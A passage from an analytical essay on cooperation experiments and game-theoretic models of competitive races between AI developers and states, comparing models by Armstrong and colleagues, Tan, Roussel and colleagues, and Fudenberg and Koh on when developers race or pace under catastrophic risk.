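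Other results are hard to explain as mistakes. In Santa Barbara, cooperation was 2.7 percentage points higher for every additional 100 points on the SAT, an American university entrance test, after controlling for how much cooperation people expected from others. Higher scorers also expected less cooperation. If people cooperated mainly because they misunderstood the game, higher scorers should have cooperated less.

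The second mover's decision is also much simpler than the decision in a public goods game. In the game with R = 6, a second mover whose partner has cooperated chooses between $6 each and $7 for themselves with $1 for the partner. More than half gave up the extra dollar. Some may have returned the favour out of habit, but few can have misunderstood which option paid them more. Confusion also doesn't easily explain the correlation with social value orientation, which is measured by having people divide money with a passive stranger, a task that requires no strategy. Confusion therefore probably inflates cooperation in public goods games and among inattentive online workers, but it can't account for all of it.

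### From students to firms and states

In the eight-game experiment, students cooperated 37 per cent of the time and online workers 49 per cent. In both groups, cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation and fell with the temptation to defect. Student experiments may therefore be a better guide to the direction of an effect than to how much people in general cooperate.

The small stakes are a larger problem, since participants in these experiments typically earned between $3 and $25. Schneider and Shields made the payoffs in two games five times as large as in two others, raising T from $7 to $35. With equal rewards, cooperation fell from 36 to 30 per cent when players chose at the same time, and from 39 to 37 per cent among second movers who knew that the other player had cooperated. These declines are small but consistent with Rabin's prediction that higher stakes weaken reciprocity.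 Gächter and colleagues cite two studies of other games in which higher stakes made little difference. Nobody has tested sums large enough to ruin or enrich the players.

Firms and states also differ from students playing for a few dollars in an experiment. Directors and ministers decide on behalf of others, and may think it wrong to give up shareholders' money or citizens' security for a rival's benefit. They have advisers and time to think, and they often know a great deal about their rivals. Estimates of α and β describe how people feel about their own earnings compared with a stranger's, so they can't be applied to a board or a cabinet. Experiments can show that cooperation tends to collapse when people expect defection, but not how much a particular company or government cares about its rival or what it expects that rival to do.

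Firms and states usually deal with each other repeatedly, so the repeated games match their situation better than the one-shot ones. Martinez-Martinez and Normann compared Prisoner's Dilemmas with different numbers of players while controlling for how easily cooperation could be an equilibrium, and group size still affected cooperation. They attribute this to the greater risk of cooperating when more people have to do the same.

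## AI developers in a single-decision race

Researchers who model the race to build powerful AI vary how much a company or government values a rival's success and work out which game the rivals are playing at each level.

In the simplest version, each developer chooses between racing and pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work allows. Many people believe that racing is dominant. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will give a decisive economic and military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats this passage as the essence of the case for racing. If Aschenbrenner is right, a developer can win everything by racing against a rival who paces, and will lose everything by pacing against a rival who races.

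Either of two ties between the rivals' payoffs can end the dilemma. First, a developer may value its rival's success because it shares the rival's aims, owns part of the rival or expects to benefit from the rival's technology. Second, a single disaster, such as a loss of human control over AI, may ruin them both. Only in the first case does a developer give weight to its rival's payoff, while the second tie exists even between developers who care nothing for each other.

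### Giving up safety for speed

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise, whatever precautions the other teams took.

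A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. If losing brings a team nothing for itself, a rival's safe win is worth a to it, where a is the weight from earlier sections, so e = 1 − a.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε becomes ε/μ more likely to win, and each win it takes from a rival is worth se. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance at

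s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With two teams and μ = 1, each takes every precaution once e is 1/2 or less. This is an equilibrium, but full safety isn't a dominant strategy at any level of enmity. Against a team with no precautions, a fully cautious team would always lose, and the winner's AI would certainly cause a disaster. It would do better to choose a safety level of 1/3 and have some chance of winning.

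In another version, each team knows only its own capability, and teams with low capability take the most risks. In a third version, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap between the top two teams matters. If the gap is Δ, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e (up to 1), because the second team would have to take too much risk to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following probabilities of disaster at μ = 1, where the largest possible difference in capability equals what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

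| Teams | Enmity e | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity and fewer teams reduce the risk in every column. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know all capabilities or only their own depends on their enmity. With two teams and e = 0.5, knowing all capabilities is safer. When teams know only their own capabilities, the risk doesn't disappear as enmity approaches zero, because a team that adds precautions may let a less capable and less careful team win. With two teams, the risk falls only to one third.

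Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, when each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows μ for real developers. At e = 1, human extinction is also no worse for a team in the model than losing the race, so the teams have less reason to be cautious than most people would.

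### A worked example

Limiting the developers to two choices makes it easier to see which game they are playing. The numbers here are illustrative. If both developers pace, each wins half the time and there is no disaster. If only one races, it wins 90 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster is 15 per cent whoever wins. If both race, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 28 per cent, roughly the chance that at least one of two independent 15 per cent risks leads to disaster. With the same payoffs as in the model above, a developer can expect the following.

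| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 1 − 0.5e | 0.85(1 − 0.9e) |
| **Developer races** | 0.85(1 − 0.1e) | 0.72(1 − 0.5e) |

Against a rival who paces, pacing is at least as good as racing when 0.15 ≥ 0.415e, so e can be at most about 0.36. Against a rival who races, the condition is 0.13 ≥ 0.405e, so e can be at most about 0.32.

| Enmity e | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | Game |
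|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.70 | pacing is dominant |
| 0.34 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.598 | 0.590 | assurance game |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.09 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Pacing is therefore dominant up to an enmity of about 0.32, where each developer values the rival's safe win at about 68 per cent of its own. This is a demanding condition for competitors, even when a single racer creates a 15 per cent chance of disaster. When enmity is between about 0.32 and 0.36, the developers are in an assurance game, and above that they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

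The result depends heavily on how much racing helps a developer win. If a lone racer won only 60 per cent of the time, pacing would be the dominant strategy up to an enmity of about 0.87. Bitter rivals may therefore pace if cutting corners only slightly improves their chances of winning.

### A disaster that ruins both

Suppose now that neither developer values the rival's win, so e = 1, but both regard a disaster as worse than losing. A safe win is still worth 1 and a safe loss 0, while a disaster is worth −D to each.

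| D | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.09 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.22 | assurance game |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | −0.48 | −0.37 | pacing is dominant |

The game changes when D reaches about 1.8 and again at about 2.1. At the second threshold, a disaster becomes bad enough, somewhat more than twice as bad as a safe win is good, that even two enemies each do best by pacing, whatever the other does.

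The second change happens only because a second racer adds to the danger. A developer facing a racer can't remove the 15 per cent risk by pacing, but it can avoid adding another 13 percentage points. If one racer were enough to create the whole risk, the risk would be 15 per cent in both cells of the right-hand column of payoffs. Racing against a racer would then be worth 0.425 − 0.15D, and pacing against one 0.085 − 0.15D. Because the expected loss from disaster, 0.15D, would be the same in both cases, racing would be better by 0.34 for any D. Both developers pacing could still be an equilibrium, but pacing could never be dominant.

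Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases his argument on this arithmetic, which he calls the cancellation effect. In his model, two players choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. A disaster lowers the payoffs of the player who deploys first and the player who waits by the same amount, so its size does not affect when they deploy. If the disaster is worse, they deploy in more situations where the expected result is a loss. Tan calls these situations the "suicide region".

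Tan contrasts this with the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In his summary, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if the misalignment risk (the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend) outweighs the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, similarly suggests that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. These results are compatible with Tan's because Abraham and colleagues consider players who have yet to decide whether to race, while Tan takes the rival's race as given. In the worked example, fear of disaster can always make two developers pace if each expects the other to, but it can make a developer pace against a determined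 racer only if a second racer would increase the danger.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, relies on the same cancellation without naming it. Each side either builds superintelligence or doesn't, and if anyone builds it, there is a probability p of doom for everyone. If doom is d times as bad as winning is good, refraining is the best response to a rival who refrains when

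p ≥ 1/(1 + d).

For d = 9 the threshold is 10 per cent, and for d = 99 it is 1 per cent. Above the threshold the game is an assurance game. Refraining becomes dominant only if doom is certain, because the post assumes that the first superintelligence will prevent or defeat any later one, so a second builder adds no risk. In a reply to a comment, the post's author accepts that refraining could be dominant over a range of risks if the loser's AI could also cause doom.

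All of this assumes that a disaster would harm both rivals equally, which is plausible for a loss of control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that a developer who wins through haste faces the same catastrophic risks as everyone else. But in Tan's model with two players, each developer counts only its own loss, D, when the total loss to both is 2D. Neither developer's payoff includes the harm to people outside the race, who may be most of humanity.

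Other dangers fall unevenly, and a loss that falls only on the racer doesn't cancel out. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that rivals who fear being dominated might attack the data centres of a country close to superintelligence. In the worked example with e = 1 and D = 0, where a safe win is worth 1, an expected loss of about 0.28 would make pacing dominant. Legal liability could have the same effect, though Tan finds that it would have to reach 2D in his model.

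Katzke and Futerman also argue that a superintelligence under full human control could destroy democracy in the country that built it, because the few people controlling it would have overwhelming power over everyone else. This would be a disaster for the country's citizens, but the people who decided to race might not see it as one.

### When only the leader pauses

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, combines both kinds of tie in a model of two states. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W, the winner's advantage, works like enmity. A disaster is worth −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and can be larger than 1. The leading state is ahead by a capability gap Δ, and σ measures technological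 uncertainty.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = 0.15/σ. At σ = 0.1, this raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent for two evenly matched states. Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It does at least as well by pausing against a state that pauses when

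C ≥ Wℓ(1 − exp(−B))/0.15 − 1,

and against a state that races when

C ≥ 0.85Wℓ(exp(B) − 1)/0.15 − 1.

A state that is further behind has a higher ℓ, so it must fear disaster more before it will pause. Roussel and colleagues call the four possible outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (both race or both pause, depending on what they expect), Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The formulas give the following ranges of C.

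| Situation | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

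The bottom row shows how a clear lead can produce Subversion. The leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Suppose that C = 2. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 62 per cent. But the leader prefers this to a mutual race because the risk of disaster falls from 15 per cent to under 6, since the state more likely to win has taken every precaution. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which is worth the added risk to a state so unlikely to win otherwise. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Subversion becomes possible once the leader would win more than about 79 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

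In the Trust range, each state would pause if it were sure the other would too. For evenly matched states, this range is much wider than the assurance range in the worked example. One reason is that only the winner's safety matters in this model, so a state that pauses against a racer reduces the danger only if it still wins.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. But in their formulas someone always wins. A higher σ makes the result depend more on luck and reduces the advantage of racing, since B falls from 1.5 to 0.75 when σ doubles. The model supports the more familiar point that rivals have less reason to race when racing gains them less.

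They also argue that states are coming to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI, citing open letters, opinion polls, an international summit and new government safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) described an American administration determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Two of the May preprint's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a reason to check the preprint's reading of the political evidence.

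### A Prisoner's Dilemma or a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they undermine it. If superintelligence could defeat a superpower's military, a state that lost control of it would be in as much danger as its enemies. Superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew very quickly, which is also when its developer would find it hardest to control. They conclude that states would rather hold back together than race, and would race only if they expected others to. This is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

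Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table, read in the usual order with the row player's payoff first, would make holding back dominant, but their text makes the intended payoffs clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Inspections to verify an agreement could therefore be sufficient even if they were far from perfect.

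But another example in the same article requires much more trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards any result of that as just as disastrous as losing control. The United States will build, even though it counts human extinction as the worst possible outcome. If it considers its own safe win as good as nobody building, it will hold back only when it is at least 90 per cent sure that China will too. The trust required ranges from 11 to 90 per cent, depending on how much better mutual restraint is than winning safely. Both examples can describe an assurance game, so we can't tell whether the race is solvable just from knowing that it is a problem of trust.

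Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in two steps. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race brings catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, misuse of AI and a gradual loss of human influence. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with a worse outcome if both sides race. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

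They give several reasons for this doubt:

- AI may improve gradually, so that a developer would need to be many steps ahead to dominate a rival, and one or two steps wouldn't be enough.
- Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, since a rival can learn from the leader's published or accessible models.
- AI companies can't yet prevent well-resourced states from stealing their models.
- A state that expected to be dominated might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
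- If AI systems began to improve one another very quickly, the leader might lose control of them, leaving no human group with the advantage.

In terms of the worked example, some of these reasons lower e, because losing becomes less terrible, and others lower the 90 per cent chance that a lone racer wins. Both changes make pacing more attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of these reasons is conclusive. For instance, developers could improve their security, and AI itself might help them do it.

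They claim that racing is no longer dominant with these final payoffs of 3, 3, 1 and 0. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because a player earns 3 against a cooperator by either choice and earns more by racing against a racer. A player with any doubt that the rival will cooperate would therefore race. To turn the game into an assurance game, the payoff for racing alone has to fall below 3. It might do so if, as they suggest in a note, human extinction could be substantially worse than a rival's domination. Their case therefore depends more on the severity of the disaster than their table shows.

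They don't say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In their view, AI developers weren't yet in a race to AGI in 2025, and racing could provoke one. A single decision can't capture how rivals respond to each other over time. Rendall and colleagues likewise wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. These judgements aren't independent, since Dung is an author of both articles and of the preprint by Roussel and colleagues.

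The dispute over whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore mostly about which payoffs to assume. Advocates of racing assume a large prize and a small risk, and under those assumptions racing is the dominant strategy. Their critics assume a smaller prize or a worse disaster. Neither side has derived the payoffs from the preferences of an actual government or company.

### Disagreement about the risk

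A developer's choice depends on how large it believes the risk is, and experts disagree widely about this. Roussel and colleagues justify their figure of 15 per cent with a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But they note that median forecasts of total extinction are often around 5 per cent. Their 15 per cent figure is therefore a judgement about a wider group of catastrophes, and nobody has measured how often racing causes one.

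The worked example shows how risky a developer must believe racing is before it will pace. Suppose each racer independently causes a disaster with probability r.

| How the developer values the outcomes | r needed to pace with a pacer | r needed for pacing to be dominant |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.3, disaster worth 0 | 12% | 14% |
| e = 0.5, disaster worth 0 | 21% | 27% |
| e = 1, disaster worth 0 | 44% | 80% |
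| e = 1, disaster worth −9 | 4.0% | 4.2% |

According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. A belief of 10 per cent doesn't determine what a developer will do. In the bottom row it is more than enough to make pacing dominant, and in each of the other rows racing is dominant. (The bottom row has a lower threshold than the post's 10 per cent for the same severity because pacers can still win the prize, whereas in the post they give it up.)

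The post's author finds it plausible that doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good. A commenter objects that the decision-makers may disagree, because rapid AI progress could determine whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. For someone who expects that, delay is also deadly, and winning quickly may be about as good as disaster is bad.

A developer that considers the risk negligible will race for any e above zero, whatever its rival does. In the worked example, if the rival paces, a developer that believes there is no risk expects 1 − 0.1e from racing and 1 − 0.5e from pacing. If the rival races, the developer expects 1 − 0.5e from racing and 1 − 0.9e from pacing.

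A worried developer who knows this can be certain that its rival will race. At e = 0.34, it would have paced with a like-minded rival, but now it races too, and by its own estimate the risk of disaster rises to 28 per cent. At e = 0.2, it still paces and the risk is 15 per cent, but the unworried developer wins nine times out of ten. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a starker result for evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one state believes C is below 1.6, the other will pause only if it believes C is above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues themselves treat C as the same for both states and leave differing beliefs to future work.

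Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. They point out that this complacency has one advantage, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to start a war to prevent it. But it also means that describing the disaster as worse won't change that government's choice, because any D multiplied by a probability of zero is zero.

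A developer that races because it sees no danger could change its choice if evidence raised its estimate of the probability of disaster. Tan argues that even "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten human survival, won't stop a race, because the winner would still take everything. That follows in his model, where both players already take the risk into account and it cancels out, but not when one rival races because it sees no danger. In the worked example with e = 0.2, pacing would become this rival's dominant strategy if a warning convinced it of the 15 and 28 per cent risks.

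## AI developers who can watch and answer each other

In a single-decision race, neither developer can respond to what the other does. Real developers see each other's releases and can speed up or slow down at any time, so a developer that slows today may persuade its rival to slow tomorrow. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about their own profits would hold back under these conditions without a government making them.

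### A race with no finish line

At every moment, each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability grows at that speed, and the frontier is the more capable firm's level. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below safety. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which stays constant or rises as the frontier pulls further ahead. Pausing ends the danger only once safety catches up with existing models.

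A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(uA − vB) until a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The parameter u measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and v how fast it shrinks with its rival's. Since u is larger than v, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r larger than u − v.

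Neither firm gives any weight to the other's profit, so only the prospect of the shared disaster could make them hold back. Pacing means advancing at speed g, the same speed as safety.

### The effective hazard and the two cutoffs

Suppose that two firms start level with each other and with safety, and that the hazard above safety is a constant h. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(u − v) without risk, which makes each unit of current profit worth 1/(r − g(u − v)). If both race, profits grow at the rate u − v but may end at any moment, and a unit is worth 1/(r − (u − v) + h). Pacing is at least as good for both when

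h ≥ (1 − g)(u − v).

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits when both race instead of pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's capability keeps growing. A leader who drops from full speed to g for a moment loses growth of (1 − g)u and escapes the hazard h, so against a rival that always races it gains by slowing only when

h > (1 − g)u.

If the hazard rises with the distance above the safety level, h in these formulas is the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety level the same value as the rising hazard does. With u = 2, v = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

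| Effective hazard | In the example | Both firms always race | Both firms pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(u − v) | below 0.5 | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)u | above 1.0 | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |

The hazard needed to sustain pacing can be high. Suppose the firms' profits would double each year if both paced and quadruple if both raced. With the example's parameters and a constant hazard, pacing could be an equilibrium only if racing carried at least a 50 per cent chance of disaster per year, and racing would remain an equilibrium up to 75 per cent. If racing increased yearly profits by only 10 per cent compared with pacing, a 9 per cent chance would be enough for pacing to be an equilibrium. The firms tolerate so much danger because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster.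 Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted some of the harm to society.

### What "only" covers

Fudenberg and Koh describe the outer regions as "racing only" and "pacing only", but their main theorem compares two particular plans. In the racing plan, both firms race in every situation. In the pacing plan, firms that are level pace once they reach safety, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead chooses its best response. The theorem covers plans that depend on the current levels of capability and safety but not on how the firms reached them.

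Below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh show that two level firms can't pace forever in equilibrium, because either could race and guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing, whatever the other did. This doesn't rule out equilibria with occasional pauses. They exclude those only when r plus the effective hazard exceeds (u² + v²)/(u − v), which is 5 in the example. The example doesn't meet this condition at r = 3, the value they use in their illustrations.

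Above the upper cutoff, racing everywhere fails because a firm that is ahead would rather slow down. But a firm that is level with a determined racer has no reason to slow down, because the racer sets the frontier and the danger stays the same. Pacing is therefore not a dominant strategy at any level of hazard in this model, for the same reason Tan gave in his model of deployment.

Even under the pacing plan, firms race if they are already too far above safety. With r = 3 and a constant hazard of 1.2, in the "pacing only" region, two firms that are level with each other will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.19 units of time. This is about seven weeks in the example where profits double or quadruple. If the wait is longer, they prefer to race, because a pause would stop their growth while leaving them exposed to the hazard. More patient firms would wait longer.

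Plans that depend on past behaviour allow other outcomes. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)u, two level firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up, and this works whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each as mutual racing. Nash described the same threat for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But firms that can cooperate in this way may not choose the safest option. If u is larger than r + h and a constant hazard lies between the two cutoffs, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

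### Why a leader might wait

A leading firm loses part of its advantage if it paces while its rival catches up. It might still pace if catching up would make the rival willing to pace too. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and r = 3, in which the leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of the follower. At that distance the leader earns about 35 per cent more. If it paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

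| Leader's choice | What happens afterwards | Value per unit of the leader's current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race immediately | both race forever | 0.345 |
| Pace until the follower catches up | both pace forever | 0.370 |
| Pace until the follower catches up | both race forever | 0.340 |

(The middle figure follows from the model's formulas.) The leader waits if it expects the follower to pace afterwards, and races if it doesn't. Either expectation can hold in equilibrium because the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs.

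A larger lead makes waiting less attractive, because the follower takes longer to catch up and the safe future is further away. In this example, once the leader is more than about 0.29 ahead, it would rather race forever than wait. At that threshold, it earns roughly 2.4 times as much as the follower. The follower has a reason to hurry, because a smaller gap makes the leader more willing to wait. If the leader starts above safety, its best plan may be to race briefly and then pause.

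Unlike the racing laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower here creates no danger until it reaches the frontier, because it only copies capabilities that already exist. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, as long as the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard isn't very capable.

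### Faster safety work

When safety advances faster, firms can advance faster without risk, so they give up less growth by pacing. With u = 2 and v = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4, and raising it to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2.

Faster safety work can also make racing less dangerous, because the gap between the frontier and safety grows more slowly. This effect favours racing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the loss of growth matters at least as much for any hazard that rises at a constant or decreasing rate, so faster safety work never makes pacing harder to sustain in their model.

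But it may not be enough to end the race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above safety. Even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance. With u = 2, v = 1 and r = 3, this holds up to a rise of about 4 per unit of distance. Although the firms would give up almost no growth by pacing, racing takes them barely above safety.

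### Progress that rivals can't see

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment, but AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at full speed.

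Pacing can't be an equilibrium at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it is an equilibrium at every lag when the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. In between, if the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag. The table gives this maximum for constant hazards with u = 2, v = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. The yearly figures again assume that profits would double each year if both firms paced.

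| Hazard | Yearly chance of disaster in a race | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56% | 0.09 (about 3 weeks) |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.27 (about 2 months) |
| 0.9 | 71% | 0.61 (about 5 months) |

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. If such an evaluator shortened the lag from three months to two weeks, it would become possible for firms facing a hazard of 0.6 to sustain pacing. Transparency wouldn't ensure that they did, because mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Below the lower cutoff, firms race even with full transparency. This version of the model also leaves out harm that an internal AI model causes before its release.

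*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier article by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can't restart once they stop. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm finds out too slowly that its rival has stopped to be able to stop in time itself. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, but it isn't when each firm observes the other perfectly. The article also varies trust, meaning how strongly a firm believes that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

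### When information makes a race more dangerous

In some single-decision models, transparency instead makes disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which a parameter, μ, sets how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 4, which makes capability matter much more, the risk of disaster is 8 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent when each also knows the other's. Teams that discover they are nearly level drop almost all their precautions, because the slightest advantage decides the race.

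Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this is only one of two effects. Rivals may also discover that they are far apart, and then they compete less and take more care. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

A preliminary version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), explains the mechanism. A team with performance x beats a team with performance y with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(x − y))), where m measures how decisive a lead in performance is. Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds to an infinite m, where the better-performing team always wins. In one simulation, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, revealing both teams' capabilities was riskier than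 letting each team know only its own when m was above about 6, and safer when m was lower. At m = 6, a team that is ahead by a tenth of the performance it could gain by dropping all precautions wins about 65 per cent of the time. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, keeping both teams ignorant of all capabilities was never more dangerous than either alternative.

In the single-decision models, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their precautions once, without seeing what the others choose, so they can't punish a rival for cutting corners or reward it for being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees what its rival is doing and can respond, so each has a reason not to provoke the other. Both firms also continue to earn profits, rather than racing to a finish line where a small lead wins everything.

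The models therefore disagree about close rivals. In the single-decision models, a race is most dangerous when the teams are level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level firms can pace together, while a firm that is far ahead may refuse to wait. An outside evaluator who reported a company's internal progress would reveal how close it was to its rivals and how fast it was moving. The effect on safety would depend on whether the companies could still slow down in response, and on how much a narrow lead was worth.

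### Assumptions that favour pacing

Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms. The most capable firm sets the frontier, so a third firm that raced would expose everyone to the hazard once it reached the frontier, even if the other two continued to pace.

Both firms also know the hazard, and each knows that the other does. If they disagreed about it, the less worried firm could start a race, as in the single-decision models, even though each can watch the other perfectly. In the example with u = 2 and v = 1, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.4 will not pace forever. If it races from a level start, a rival that believes the hazard is 0.9 does best to race too.

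Finally, safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model advances at a fixed speed without anyone paying for it. AI companies fund much of the actual safety research themselves, and each might prefer to leave the cost to its rival, since safety protects both. In the single-decision race studied in the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues, the danger grows as the overall risk depends more on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, partly because each team relies on the other to be careful. If something similar happened in Fudenberg and Koh's model, g would fall and pacing would become harder to sustain.

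### A race played by people

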